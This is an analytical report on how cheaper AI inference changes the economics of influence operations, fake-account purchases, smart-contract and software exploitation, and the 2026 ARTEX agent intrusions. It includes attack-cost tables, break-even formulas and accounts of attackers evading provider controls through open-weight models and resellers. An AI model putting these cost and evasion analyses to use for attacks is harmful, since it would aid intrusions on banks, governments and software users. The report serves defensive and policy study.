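As with fraud, OpenAI's reports leave out groups that it missed or that use downloaded models, so the operations it describes may be the careless ones. Even OpenAI's customers may do most of their work elsewhere. In February 2026, the company described a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But the user also asked it to edit reports on covert campaigns, and OpenAI learned from those reports of an effort it called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained."

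The Latin American case also shows that an operation can reach many people before anyone identifies who is behind it. Nobody had previously attributed the campaigns to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). The low reach of most known operations is therefore weak evidence about how many people the most skilled ones reach.

Large audiences are harder to hide than AI use, however. When a false story reaches hundreds of thousands of people, journalists and researchers can see it without access to anyone's chatbot records, as they did with the Talarico video. An operation that works slowly across many small communities, as Schroeder and colleagues fear, could more easily go undetected. Neither OpenAI's reports nor counts of viral posts can rule that out. To detect such an operation, platforms would have to look for coordination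 among accounts and give outside researchers enough data to check.

### What a fake account costs

Every persona needs an account, and most platforms require new users to enter a code texted to a phone number. Vendors with large collections of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to people who want fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

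The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table applies these prices to the swarm of 5,000 personas, assuming that platforms remove each account after ten days on average, so the operator has to replace 500 a day. Inference adds $105 a day at Luna's prices.

| Country of registration | Price per verification | Replacing 500 accounts | Total daily cost | Saving from a tenfold cut in token prices |
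|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $40 | $145 | 65% |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $50 | $155 | 61% |
| United States | $0.26 | $130 | $235 | 40% |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,620 | $1,725 | 5% |
| Japan | $4.93 | $2,465 | $2,570 | 4% |

Cheaper tokens would greatly reduce the cost of the swarm with British accounts but barely affect the cost of the one with Japanese accounts. The table leaves out staff and equipment to hide where the accounts operate from, so the real percentage savings would be smaller everywhere.

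Verification prices also vary by platform, averaging $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X or Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok or LinkedIn, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Even the cheapest verification costs over a thousand times as much as having Luna write one short post. An account can publish many posts, so the cost per post depends on how long the account survives.

Cheaper tokens don't make account verification cheaper, because the vendor still has to obtain a working phone number. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. Vendors can buy virtual numbers in bulk for less, but these can often be identified as belonging to a business service, and many platforms block them. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and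 over 90% with another, mostly because of the difference between virtual and physical SIMs. If a buyer also pays for failed attempts, a 21% success rate means each working account costs almost five times the advertised price.

Strict rules in one country provide only partial protection. An account registered in Russia can post about American politics on Facebook without most readers noticing, so an operator can buy the cheapest accounts. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, which makes local numbers more valuable. In the month before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence operations were probably buying accounts, though they cannot identify the buyers from prices alone.

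If other platforms showed each account's country of origin, as X now does, local numbers could matter there too, but many vendors already sell ways around such labels. Governments can also restrict supply. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, too late for the average prices above to show its full effect. Russia banned registering accounts for other people, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers, though they still sold numbers from other countries.

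Vendors can also spread the cost of a SIM card, since one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. AI does not make phone numbers cheaper, but it can reduce how many an operator needs. Fake accounts with varied, natural posts may last longer before platforms remove them. If the accounts in the example lasted 100 days instead of ten, replacing the Japanese ones would cost about $250 a day instead of $2,465. Phone checks therefore remain expensive for propagandists only if platforms keep finding and removing fake accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators already asking ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, which would also cut the labour of running each account.

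## Searching software for exploitable flaws

Someone searching software for exploitable flaws needs little besides a copy of the software and a model, whereas fake accounts require phone numbers and scams require somewhere to receive money. The attacker has the model examine one program after another, or the same program many times, and most attempts find nothing. Each failed attempt uses some tokens but hardly any labour, so inference can be most of the cost of finding a flaw.

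Victims can't detect much of this work, because an attacker can test an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) on a private copy of the software as often as necessary. Only the company that provides the model might see the attempts, and it won't if the attacker runs a downloaded model. A tenfold cut in inference prices should therefore matter more here than in most fraud or propaganda.

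### Anthropic's smart-contract study

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Researchers can measure hacks of these contracts in dollars, because anyone can see how much a contract holds and a thief can take it directly. In a study Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts in simulation.

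The benchmark, SCONE-bench, consists of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, an AI agent received the source code, a private copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes to write an exploit. With eight tries at each contract, ten models together exploited 207 and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

The models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. In simulation, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents had exploited only 2% of these contracts, for about $5,000. The simulated takings had doubled roughly every 1.3 months, though two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. The amount a thief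 could take from a contract depended mainly on how much it held, and almost not at all on its complexity.

These results are weak evidence about profit, because every contract in the benchmark had a known flaw. A real attacker also has to pay for searching contracts that turn out to be sound. To include that cost, Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months. They kept only those that used a standard token format, had traded recently, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available to trade, which left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws.

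Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The model found two new flaws, which it could have exploited to take $3,694 in total. The average flaw therefore cost $1,738 to find and would have brought in $1,847, a profit of $109.

Both flaws put real money at risk, and the researchers could not reach either developer. An anonymous benefactor rescued the funds exposed by one flaw and returned them to their owners. An attacker exploited the other flaw to take about $1,000, four days after the AI agent found it.

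### The break-even value of a target

If inference is the only cost, a search pays for itself when the average vulnerable contract is worth more than

v* = i / p

where i is the cost of examining one contract and p is the share of contracts in which the model finds a usable flaw. Here p is two in 2,849, or about one in 1,425, so v* is $1,738. At a tenth of the price it is $174.

A thief would have other costs, such as laundering the cryptocurrency. The table also shows the result assuming these costs come to $500 per theft.

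| | At 2025 prices | At a tenth of those prices |
|---|---|---|
| Examining one contract | $1.22 | $0.12 |
| Examining all 2,849 | $3,476 | $348 |
| Break-even value, inference only | $1,738 | $174 |
| Break-even value with $500 of other costs | $2,238 | $674 |
| Profit from the scan, inference only | $218 | $3,346 |
| Profit with $500 of other costs per theft | −$782 | $2,346 |

If inference is the only cost, the price cut raises the profit about 15-fold, because inference took 94% of the proceeds at the original price. With the other costs included, the cut turns a loss into a profit. The tailored phishing campaign described earlier was profitable before any price cut, and cheaper tokens barely changed its costs.

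Cheaper scanning could also make less valuable targets profitable. The researchers' last filter removed about 20,650 contracts with less than $1,000 available to trade. At $1.22 each, scanning them would cost about $25,200. If flaws were as common among them as among the remaining contracts, the attacker would find 14 or 15, probably worth less than $15,000 altogether. At a tenth of the price, the scan would cost about $2,500 and could well make money.

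That tenfold price cut may already have happened. Xiao and colleagues ran their scan in October 2025, and at Roodman's average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, prices fall tenfold in about 11 months. Nobody has established that this rate holds for hacking.

Newer models also need fewer tokens. Across four generations of Claude models, the median tokens per successful exploit fell by 70%, so the same amount of computing produced about 3.4 times as many exploits. This comparison covers only successful attacks on vulnerable contracts. Most of a scan's cost comes from contracts where the agent finds nothing, so the saving on a whole scan could be smaller. Xiao and colleagues still regard their cost per flaw as a rough upper bound, because an attacker could skip unpromising contracts and a better model would find flaws that GPT-5 missed.

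This calculation also assumes flaws stay equally common. If owners and rival thieves run the same scans, fewer will remain. A tenfold fall in p would cancel out the tenfold price cut and return the break-even value to $1,738.

### Ordinary software

A web browser or an accounting program doesn't hold money itself, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one needs enough victims to cover the cost of the exploit. Ordinary programs can also be much larger than smart contracts, so a thorough search can use far more tokens.

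One 100-million-token attempt to break into AISI's simulated network cost $12,500 with Mythos, about 10,000 times as much as examining one smart contract. Although the goal was not to discover new flaws, a long search for them in a large program could plausibly use as many tokens.

Suppose an attacker needs ten attempts of that size, costing $125,000 in total, to find a flaw and build an exploit. If the attacker earns $10 per victim, making a profit takes more than 12,500 victims. At a tenth of the price, it would take just over 1,250. Cheaper inference therefore puts at risk the less popular software that criminals used to ignore.

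Serious flaws can now also be found quickly, at least by experts with good models. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP, a programming language used on the servers of about 70% of websites, and it reported a critical flaw 12 days later. An audit in 2024 had led one of PHP's developers to the first signs of the same problem, but nobody found a way to exploit it at the time.

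### What a small budget can buy

Companies and governments test whether new models can help with hacking, but the result depends on how much the tester spends. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes experiments at Princeton University on an AI agent that attempts standard hacking exercises. With eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, costing about $36, an adversary could raise the agent's success rate by more than 40% compared with the original version. At the $2.74 an hour customers were paying in October 2026, the same computing would cost about $22.

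The simplest of the five methods that Wei describes is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of finding an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. A tester who stops after one attempt would probably report that the model had failed. An attacker who could afford ten attempts can afford 100 after a tenfold price cut.

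Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Xiao and colleagues also found that extra runs helped the latest models less than they helped models a year earlier. Retrying is safe only where a failed attempt leaves no lasting trace. That is true of a private copy of a program but often not of a company's live network, so cheap retries help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

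An assessment should therefore state how many attempts the tester allowed, how many tokens each could use, what they cost, and whether the tester tried to improve the agent. The tests of Kimi K3 come close to this: the model succeeded in one of ten attempts at a task for which AISI's budget is 100 million tokens per attempt. A reader can work out the cost at today's prices and update it when they change. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an assessment that spends $1,000 shows what an attacker could do a year later for about $77. The results of a cheap test can therefore go out of date within months, even if nobody releases a better model.

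### Do defenders gain as much?

Owners can search their own software before releasing it, and they have less to search than an attacker does. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, suggests that organisations use AI to check their own code before deploying it. A thief has to scan about 1,425 smart contracts to find one flaw, while a developer has to scan only their own contract. Each of the two developers in Anthropic's study could probably have found the flaw for about $1.22.

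A company that keeps its source code private can also give its model more information than an attacker has. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, and Xiao and colleagues expect it to shrink for private code as agents get better at working out how a program operates without its source code.

Defenders may have better models too. The security company NCC Group argues that attackers must stay hidden, while defenders can openly use the most capable systems. Some AI developers also reserve their strongest security tools for approved defenders.

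Software makers used these advantages in 2026. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, and the AI-assisted intrusions of that autumn used already known weaknesses.

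This fits the hypothesis that cheap inference favours defenders, but it is weak evidence. Many of the repaired flaws might never have attracted an attacker. The number of fixes also does not show how many flaws remain, and criminals may have been slower than software companies to adopt the new tools. Horne himself expected attacks to increase, because people could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a far larger scale.

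Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, made the opposing case in September, arguing that attackers can give AI more freedom (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an agent can check whether it has succeeded and keep trying until it does. Defenders often can't check their results this way, because a week without incidents may mean that a defence worked or that nobody attacked.

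Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker whose attack fails has usually lost only that attempt, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon concluded that a person must weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He considered autonomous defence an unsolved problem and advised organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means in the meantime.

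His argument applies more to changing live systems than to searching code. A developer's model can test a suspected flaw on a private copy just as an attacker's can, and get the same clear result. This fits the hope expressed in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI wrote with the NCSC, that AI can help defenders harden their systems, detect attacks and respond to them. The harder part is repairing the flaw and installing the repair without breaking anything.

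### Fixing costs more than finding

Suppose a developer spends $2,000 on tokens to find a flaw and $18,000 on staff time to write, test and release the fix. A tenfold cut in token prices reduces the total from $20,000 to $18,200, a saving of 9%. An attacker who spends the same $2,000 on the search and can exploit the flaw almost immediately saves nearly 90%. These figures are illustrative, but the attacker saves a larger share wherever people are needed to fix a flaw but not to exploit it.

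For a large company, $18,200 is still a small price for a repair that can protect every user. A volunteer project may not have anyone available to do the work, even if it could pay them.

PHP's security team faced this shortage in 2026. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) writes that AI had made reports much cheaper to produce and that the project was getting far more of them. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team announced 15 vulnerabilities. It closed another 106 reports because they did not describe a vulnerability, duplicated an earlier report or contained a problem the team could not reproduce. The team used AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still judged each one and wrote or reviewed every patch. Daubois notes that ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one.

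So cheaper inference helped the team sort its queue, but it also helped outsiders submit more reports. Even correct reports add to the team's work, as at curl.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The critical PHP flaw that Calif reported in August shows how these forces combine. It was one of two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could each let a stranger take control of a server under the right conditions.

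The PHP project had known of a possible problem since 2024. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team developed several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or causing other trouble. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix. With no known way to exploit the problem, work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay a structural failure and blamed the decision process and a lack of resources.

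The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but outside reports revealed the full danger. Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on 11 August, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. When several teams find a flaw within two weeks, an attacker with a similar model could probably find it too.

Calif found the flaw in 12 days, but the project then took 71 days to release a fix, even though it made the work its top priority and developers eventually worked through weekends. The project used part of that time to give the fix to the largest web-hosting companies before the public announcement. The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online two days before the planned release, and the project published its patches the next day, 21 October.

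Some attackers had started earlier. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon detected attempts on 17 October. Whittaker (2026) infers in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

The internet company Cloudflare counted thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed. A German official said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than his agency had expected, but a researcher at the start-up Tolmo said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day.

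Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution, so customers lost access even though officials knew of no successful attack. This supports Chismon's point that defending a live system can be disruptive.

By 26 October there was still no sign of mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had captured 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but had deliberately made the servers easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws and then withdrawn the claim.

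### Why the mass attack did not come

Whittaker credits much of the good outcome to the coordinated release, which got the repair to the largest hosts before most attackers knew what to look for. One of the most important safeguards therefore protected the potential targets directly, and no limit on access to AI models seems to have helped as much. Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit.

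Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the whole industry had spent its token budgets on PHP2Shell for almost a week, but he was still firm that no one could exploit the flaws reliably and indiscriminately. The scarce input in this case was probably the skill to build an exploit that works on many differently configured servers. Cheaper tokens would have paid for more attempts, but many attackers were already making huge numbers of attempts without success.

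Skilled people could overcome the obstacle. The head of Trail of Bits, which had been auditing PHP for the project, said the company had an exploit that worked against standard configurations. The company had not released it publicly. Less skilled attackers may catch up as models improve, and the price of inference will then determine how many can afford to try.

Someone disclosed another serious flaw two days after the October patches, and its fix was not due until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). For nearly four weeks, attackers could read about a flaw that the project had not repaired. The November update fixed seven critical flaws, including one that remained because an October repair was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, news emerged of another flaw that reopened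 a similar line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Haste had probably made the repairs less reliable, but waiting longer would have left more servers exposed.

On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that attackers had not broken into websites on a large scale by then. There may still have been smaller or undetected break-ins, and many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

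How attractive those servers remain depends on how quickly their owners update them. As before, the attacker needs more than K/m victims, where K is the cost of the exploit and m the profit per victim. If N servers originally had the flaw and a share u is still unpatched, the attack can pay only if

u·N > K/m

If owners reduce the unpatched share from 50% to 5%, the attacker needs ten times as many servers to have had the flaw originally, but a tenfold fall in K cancels that protection. If somebody publishes a reliable exploit, K drops to almost nothing for everyone else, whatever tokens cost. Servers still unpatched then have to rely on other defences.

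## The ARTEX intrusions of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, attackers used ARTEX, a free program that runs teams of AI agents, to break into banks, ministries and companies. They mostly exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix, whereas the PHP attacks of the same months depended on newly discovered flaws. The token count for one of the ARTEX intrusions has been published, so its inference cost can be estimated.

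### From release to withdrawal

ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone try to break into its systems so that it can fix the weak points. It has no model of its own and connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026). The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents plan and carry out the work.

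A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in August, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Attackers were using it within weeks. The first breaches at South Korean banks became known on 30 September, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). On 8 October the developer announced an end to public versions and support because of the misuse. The GitHub page then disappeared.

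On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and states were still using ARTEX, and that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition were spreading. In early December it issued another warning about AI-assisted attacks.

### The South Korean banks

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) was the first detailed account of the bank attacks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, traced them to a single internet address, where the attacker had left files publicly accessible. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-flash, a cheap Chinese model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and Grok 4.6, an American one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026),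 CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably bought access to DeepSeek through a middleman who resells other companies' models.

The breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. About 40,000 were customers of Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 of Shinhan Bank. KB Kookmin Bank reported only 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. South Korea's financial regulator warned customers to expect phishing and loan scams, since a scammer with such records doesn't need to research each victim.

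CrowdStrike believed the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who wanted money. But the attacker seems to have had no specific plan for making any, and asked Claude for help finding groups on the messaging service Telegram that trade in Korean data. An attacker who has to make a profit on average would normally work out how to sell the data before stealing it, but this theft was apparently cheap enough to try before working that out.

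### Vapor Panda and the count of victims

The second case was much larger. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese state-backed espionage group that the company first identified in 2021. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, a European prime minister's office, American defence and semiconductor organisations, and telephone companies.

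A person directed the agents and stepped in at important decisions. Human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive quoted in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026). Many of the extra commands may have achieved nothing, in which case the ratio overstates the gain in useful work.

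Reports of the number of victims differ widely because they count different things. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives nine confirmed victims, where CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside the network after getting in. CrowdStrike saw attempts on accounts or logins at 12 or more other organisations. The headline of Kapko's article gives 140, or 70% of 200, based on CrowdStrike's statement to Kapko that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it "moderate confidence" of a successful intrusion.

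Nine is therefore a minimum and 140 an estimate, so the success rate could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 70%. Both numbers come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that no government or victim had confirmed the findings. The more general claim that attackers have misused ARTEX is much more widely supported. Microsoft linked ARTEX to an attack by a different Chinese group on customers of the software company ConnectWise, and Amazon and the FBI described further cases.

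### What 1.4 billion tokens cost

CrowdStrike reports that Vapor Panda's planning agents used "on the order of 1.4 billion input tokens" in a single intrusion, 14 times what AISI allows for an attempt on its simulated network. Totals can get this high because agents keep rereading their own notes. A planner that reads 50,000 tokens of findings before every step reaches 1.4 billion after 28,000 steps. Kapko reports requests as often as every ten seconds, and at that rate 28,000 steps take a little over three days.

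CrowdStrike's figure is in tokens, so the cost in dollars depends on the price per token. The last column of the table assumes that 90% of the input is cached and billed at a tenth of the normal rate.

| Price per million input tokens | Cost at full price | Cost with 90% cached |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (GPT-4 in 2023) | $42,000 | no such discount in 2023 |
| $1 | $1,400 | $266 |
| $0.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $280 | $53 |
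| $0.14 (DeepSeek in 2024) | $196 | $37 |
| $0.10 | $140 | $27 |

The DeepSeek row uses the company's 2024 price as a stand-in for whatever Vapor Panda paid. The token count covers only planning in one intrusion, and leaves out the agents that carried out the plans and everything the models wrote. CrowdStrike inferred that the whole operation used far more tokens.

GPT-4 could not have carried out this intrusion at any price, so the $42,000 is not what the intrusion would have cost in 2023. In Anthropic's smart-contract study, even the agents of late 2024 could exploit only 2% of the recent contracts, and GPT-4 was more than a year and a half older. The table shows how far the price of a token has fallen, not how far the cost of an intrusion by AI has fallen.

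The attackers also didn't need the best model of 2026. At the rate implied by AISI's tests, 1.4 billion tokens from Mythos would cost $175,000. As a better model, Mythos might finish with a tenth as many tokens, but that would still cost $17,500, many times the DeepSeek bill.

Human labour is probably the fairer comparison. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in AISI's simulated attack would cost $1,000, and 1.4 billion tokens cost less than that at any price below 71 cents per million. If the real intrusion would have taken an expert 200 hours, the threshold rises to $7.14 per million. GPT-4's original price is above both thresholds, and DeepSeek's is below both. At some point between those two prices, it became cheaper to have a machine do the planning than an expert, provided that the machine was good enough.

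### Inference as a share of the campaign's cost

Vapor Panda also needed people. If three operators worked ten hours a day for 11 days at $50 an hour, they would cost $16,500, or $82.50 for each of 200 targets. Attacking the average target probably took fewer tokens than the intrusion that CrowdStrike singled out, since many attempts presumably ended early, so the next table also includes a tenth of that number. All rows use DeepSeek's price of $0.14.

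| Planning tokens per target | Inference per target | Inference share | Saving from a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million, 90% cached | $3.72 | 4% | 4% |
| 140 million, full price | $19.60 | 19% | 17% |
| 1.4 billion, 90% cached | $37.24 | 31% | 28% |
| 1.4 billion, full price | $196.00 | 70% | 63% |

The inference share could thus be anywhere from negligible to dominant. Counting the agents that carried out the plans would raise it, while counting servers, malicious software and the staff who read the stolen documents would lower it.

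The campaign was cheap even on the most expensive row, which comes to $55,700 for all 200 targets, or about $6,200 for each confirmed victim and $400 for each of the 140. An intelligence service would surely pay that for a foreign ministry's correspondence. It might even pay $8.4 million, the cost of planning for 200 targets at GPT-4's old price. The person who attacked the South Korean banks almost certainly could not have paid $42,000 per bank. Cheap tokens therefore probably mattered more to the bank attacker, while in the larger campaign they let a group that already had money go after many more targets.

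### Price, ability, a free framework and weak refusals

Tokens had become cheaper, models had improved, someone had released a free framework for using them, and the cheapest capable models rarely refused requests. Because all of this happened within a short time, it is impossible to tell from the intrusions what effect price alone had.

People who investigated the attacks tend to name several causes together, and none of those cited here ranked them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to the hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which a program uses a model.) *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (BigGo ファイナンス, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked hackers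 favoured DeepSeek for its high performance, low running costs and relatively weak restrictions on hacking. The FBI gave nearly the same reasons for the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models among ARTEX users.

CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Silicon Data's average token price hardly moved over the same period, from 97 cents at the end of August to about 95 cents in October, so changes in that price can't have caused attacks to nearly triple. The release of a free framework in August fits the timing much better. However, the index does not track DeepSeek's own prices, and CrowdStrike may have found more cases in October partly because it had learned what to look for.

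Attackers were already benefiting from AI before they had ARTEX. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported on 25 August that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. TeamT5 based this finding on a before-and-after comparison, so other factors may also have contributed to the increase. By then, the security company Palo Alto Networks had also documented an autonomous agent running on DeepSeek that targeted more than 460 systems.

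Low prices look most like a precondition. If DeepSeek's tokens had cost ten times as much, planning the reported intrusion would have cost about $1,960 without caching. A state would still have gone ahead, perhaps against fewer targets. But everyone else would have gotten less use from a free framework, because it saves the work of writing the program without reducing the cost of running it.

Officials disagree somewhat about whether ARTEX gave attackers new abilities. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people could now hack easily with AI "even without specialized skills", and the FBI also wrote of attackers with minimal expertise. The NCSC stressed that typical attackers already had access to the tools the agents used. The two views may describe different attackers. Vapor Panda had years of experience, and CrowdStrike saw ARTEX as a way for a small team to pursue more targets,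 which Rodriguez and colleagues would call throughput uplift. A beginner who could not have planned an intrusion also gains a new ability. The bank case might be an example, but nothing published establishes how skilled the attacker was.

Events in Japan suggest that more than two groups were behind the increase. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that the security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae linked about 20 targets to one attack system and found six more sets of attack infrastructure that used AI. Eight companies disclosed leaks in September or October. Eight out of 20 is not a success rate, because the two figures may not cover the same companies, and companies cannot disclose breaches they have not noticed.

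### Withdrawing the code

The developer's withdrawal came too late to do much good. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later, and 村田 (2026) reported in *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* that modified versions were multiplying by 23 October. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the public internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers or curious researchers. The real number of installations was probably much higher, since careful users would keep their panels private.

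Once thousands of people can copy a program, its author can only stop improving it. ARTEX could then fall behind newer models and defences, but other people are already maintaining their own versions of it, and the NCSC named five other frameworks that attackers could use instead. Even a successful recall of ARTEX would have delayed many attackers by no more than the time it takes to learn a different program.

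### Why provider controls did not stop the attacks

AI companies had some chance to intervene. The bank attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, alongside ARTEX. Claude Code can also run on other companies' models, and the attacker used it with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in at least some sessions, so it is unclear how much of the work Anthropic's models did. Vapor Panda paid for a subscription to a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Any controls these providers had did not prevent the breaches, but they may have blocked parts of the work or forced the attackers to switch models.

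Penetration testing is a hard case for any provider because professional testers and attackers ask the model for the same help. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which the model has no way to verify. A provider that grants every such request has no safeguard, but refusing them all would lose honest customers and leave defenders without a useful tool. The FBI found that DeepSeek's models showed no observable guardrails against work presented as penetration testing.

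DeepSeek could make its models stricter, but the effect would be limited because they are open-weight. People can run a downloaded model on a private or rented machine, where DeepSeek has no account to close and receives no record of the requests. DeepSeek can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but users can alter their copy with further training, and this ability to customise the models is one reason they are popular with Chinese hackers. Releasing a stricter version later would not replace the copies people already have.

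The bank attacker apparently didn't run the model on a private machine. If CrowdStrike is right about the reseller, some company was running the model and could have inspected the requests. That company may not have been DeepSeek, since anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. If the company had refused the requests, the attacker could have tried other hosts or, as a last resort, a private machine.

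The earlier example of a rented H100 chip gives a rough cost for the last resort. At $3.10 an hour and 7.2 million tokens an hour, 1.4 billion tokens take 194 hours and cost about $600, or $400 more than at DeepSeek's 2024 price. Musser's argument implies that monitoring by providers could add at most about $400 to the attacker's costs. The $600 estimate could be well off in either direction. Chips read input faster than they write output, which would lower it, but a large model needs several chips at once, which would raise it. Still, the added cost would have to be far more than $400 to deter an attack on a bank.

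### Known weaknesses and basic practice

Measures at the targets themselves had a better record. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) said that none of the weaknesses the agency had seen attackers exploit were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. Meyers agreed that only the speed and scale of the intrusions were new. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the agents exploited keys that the victim had not changed since 2022.

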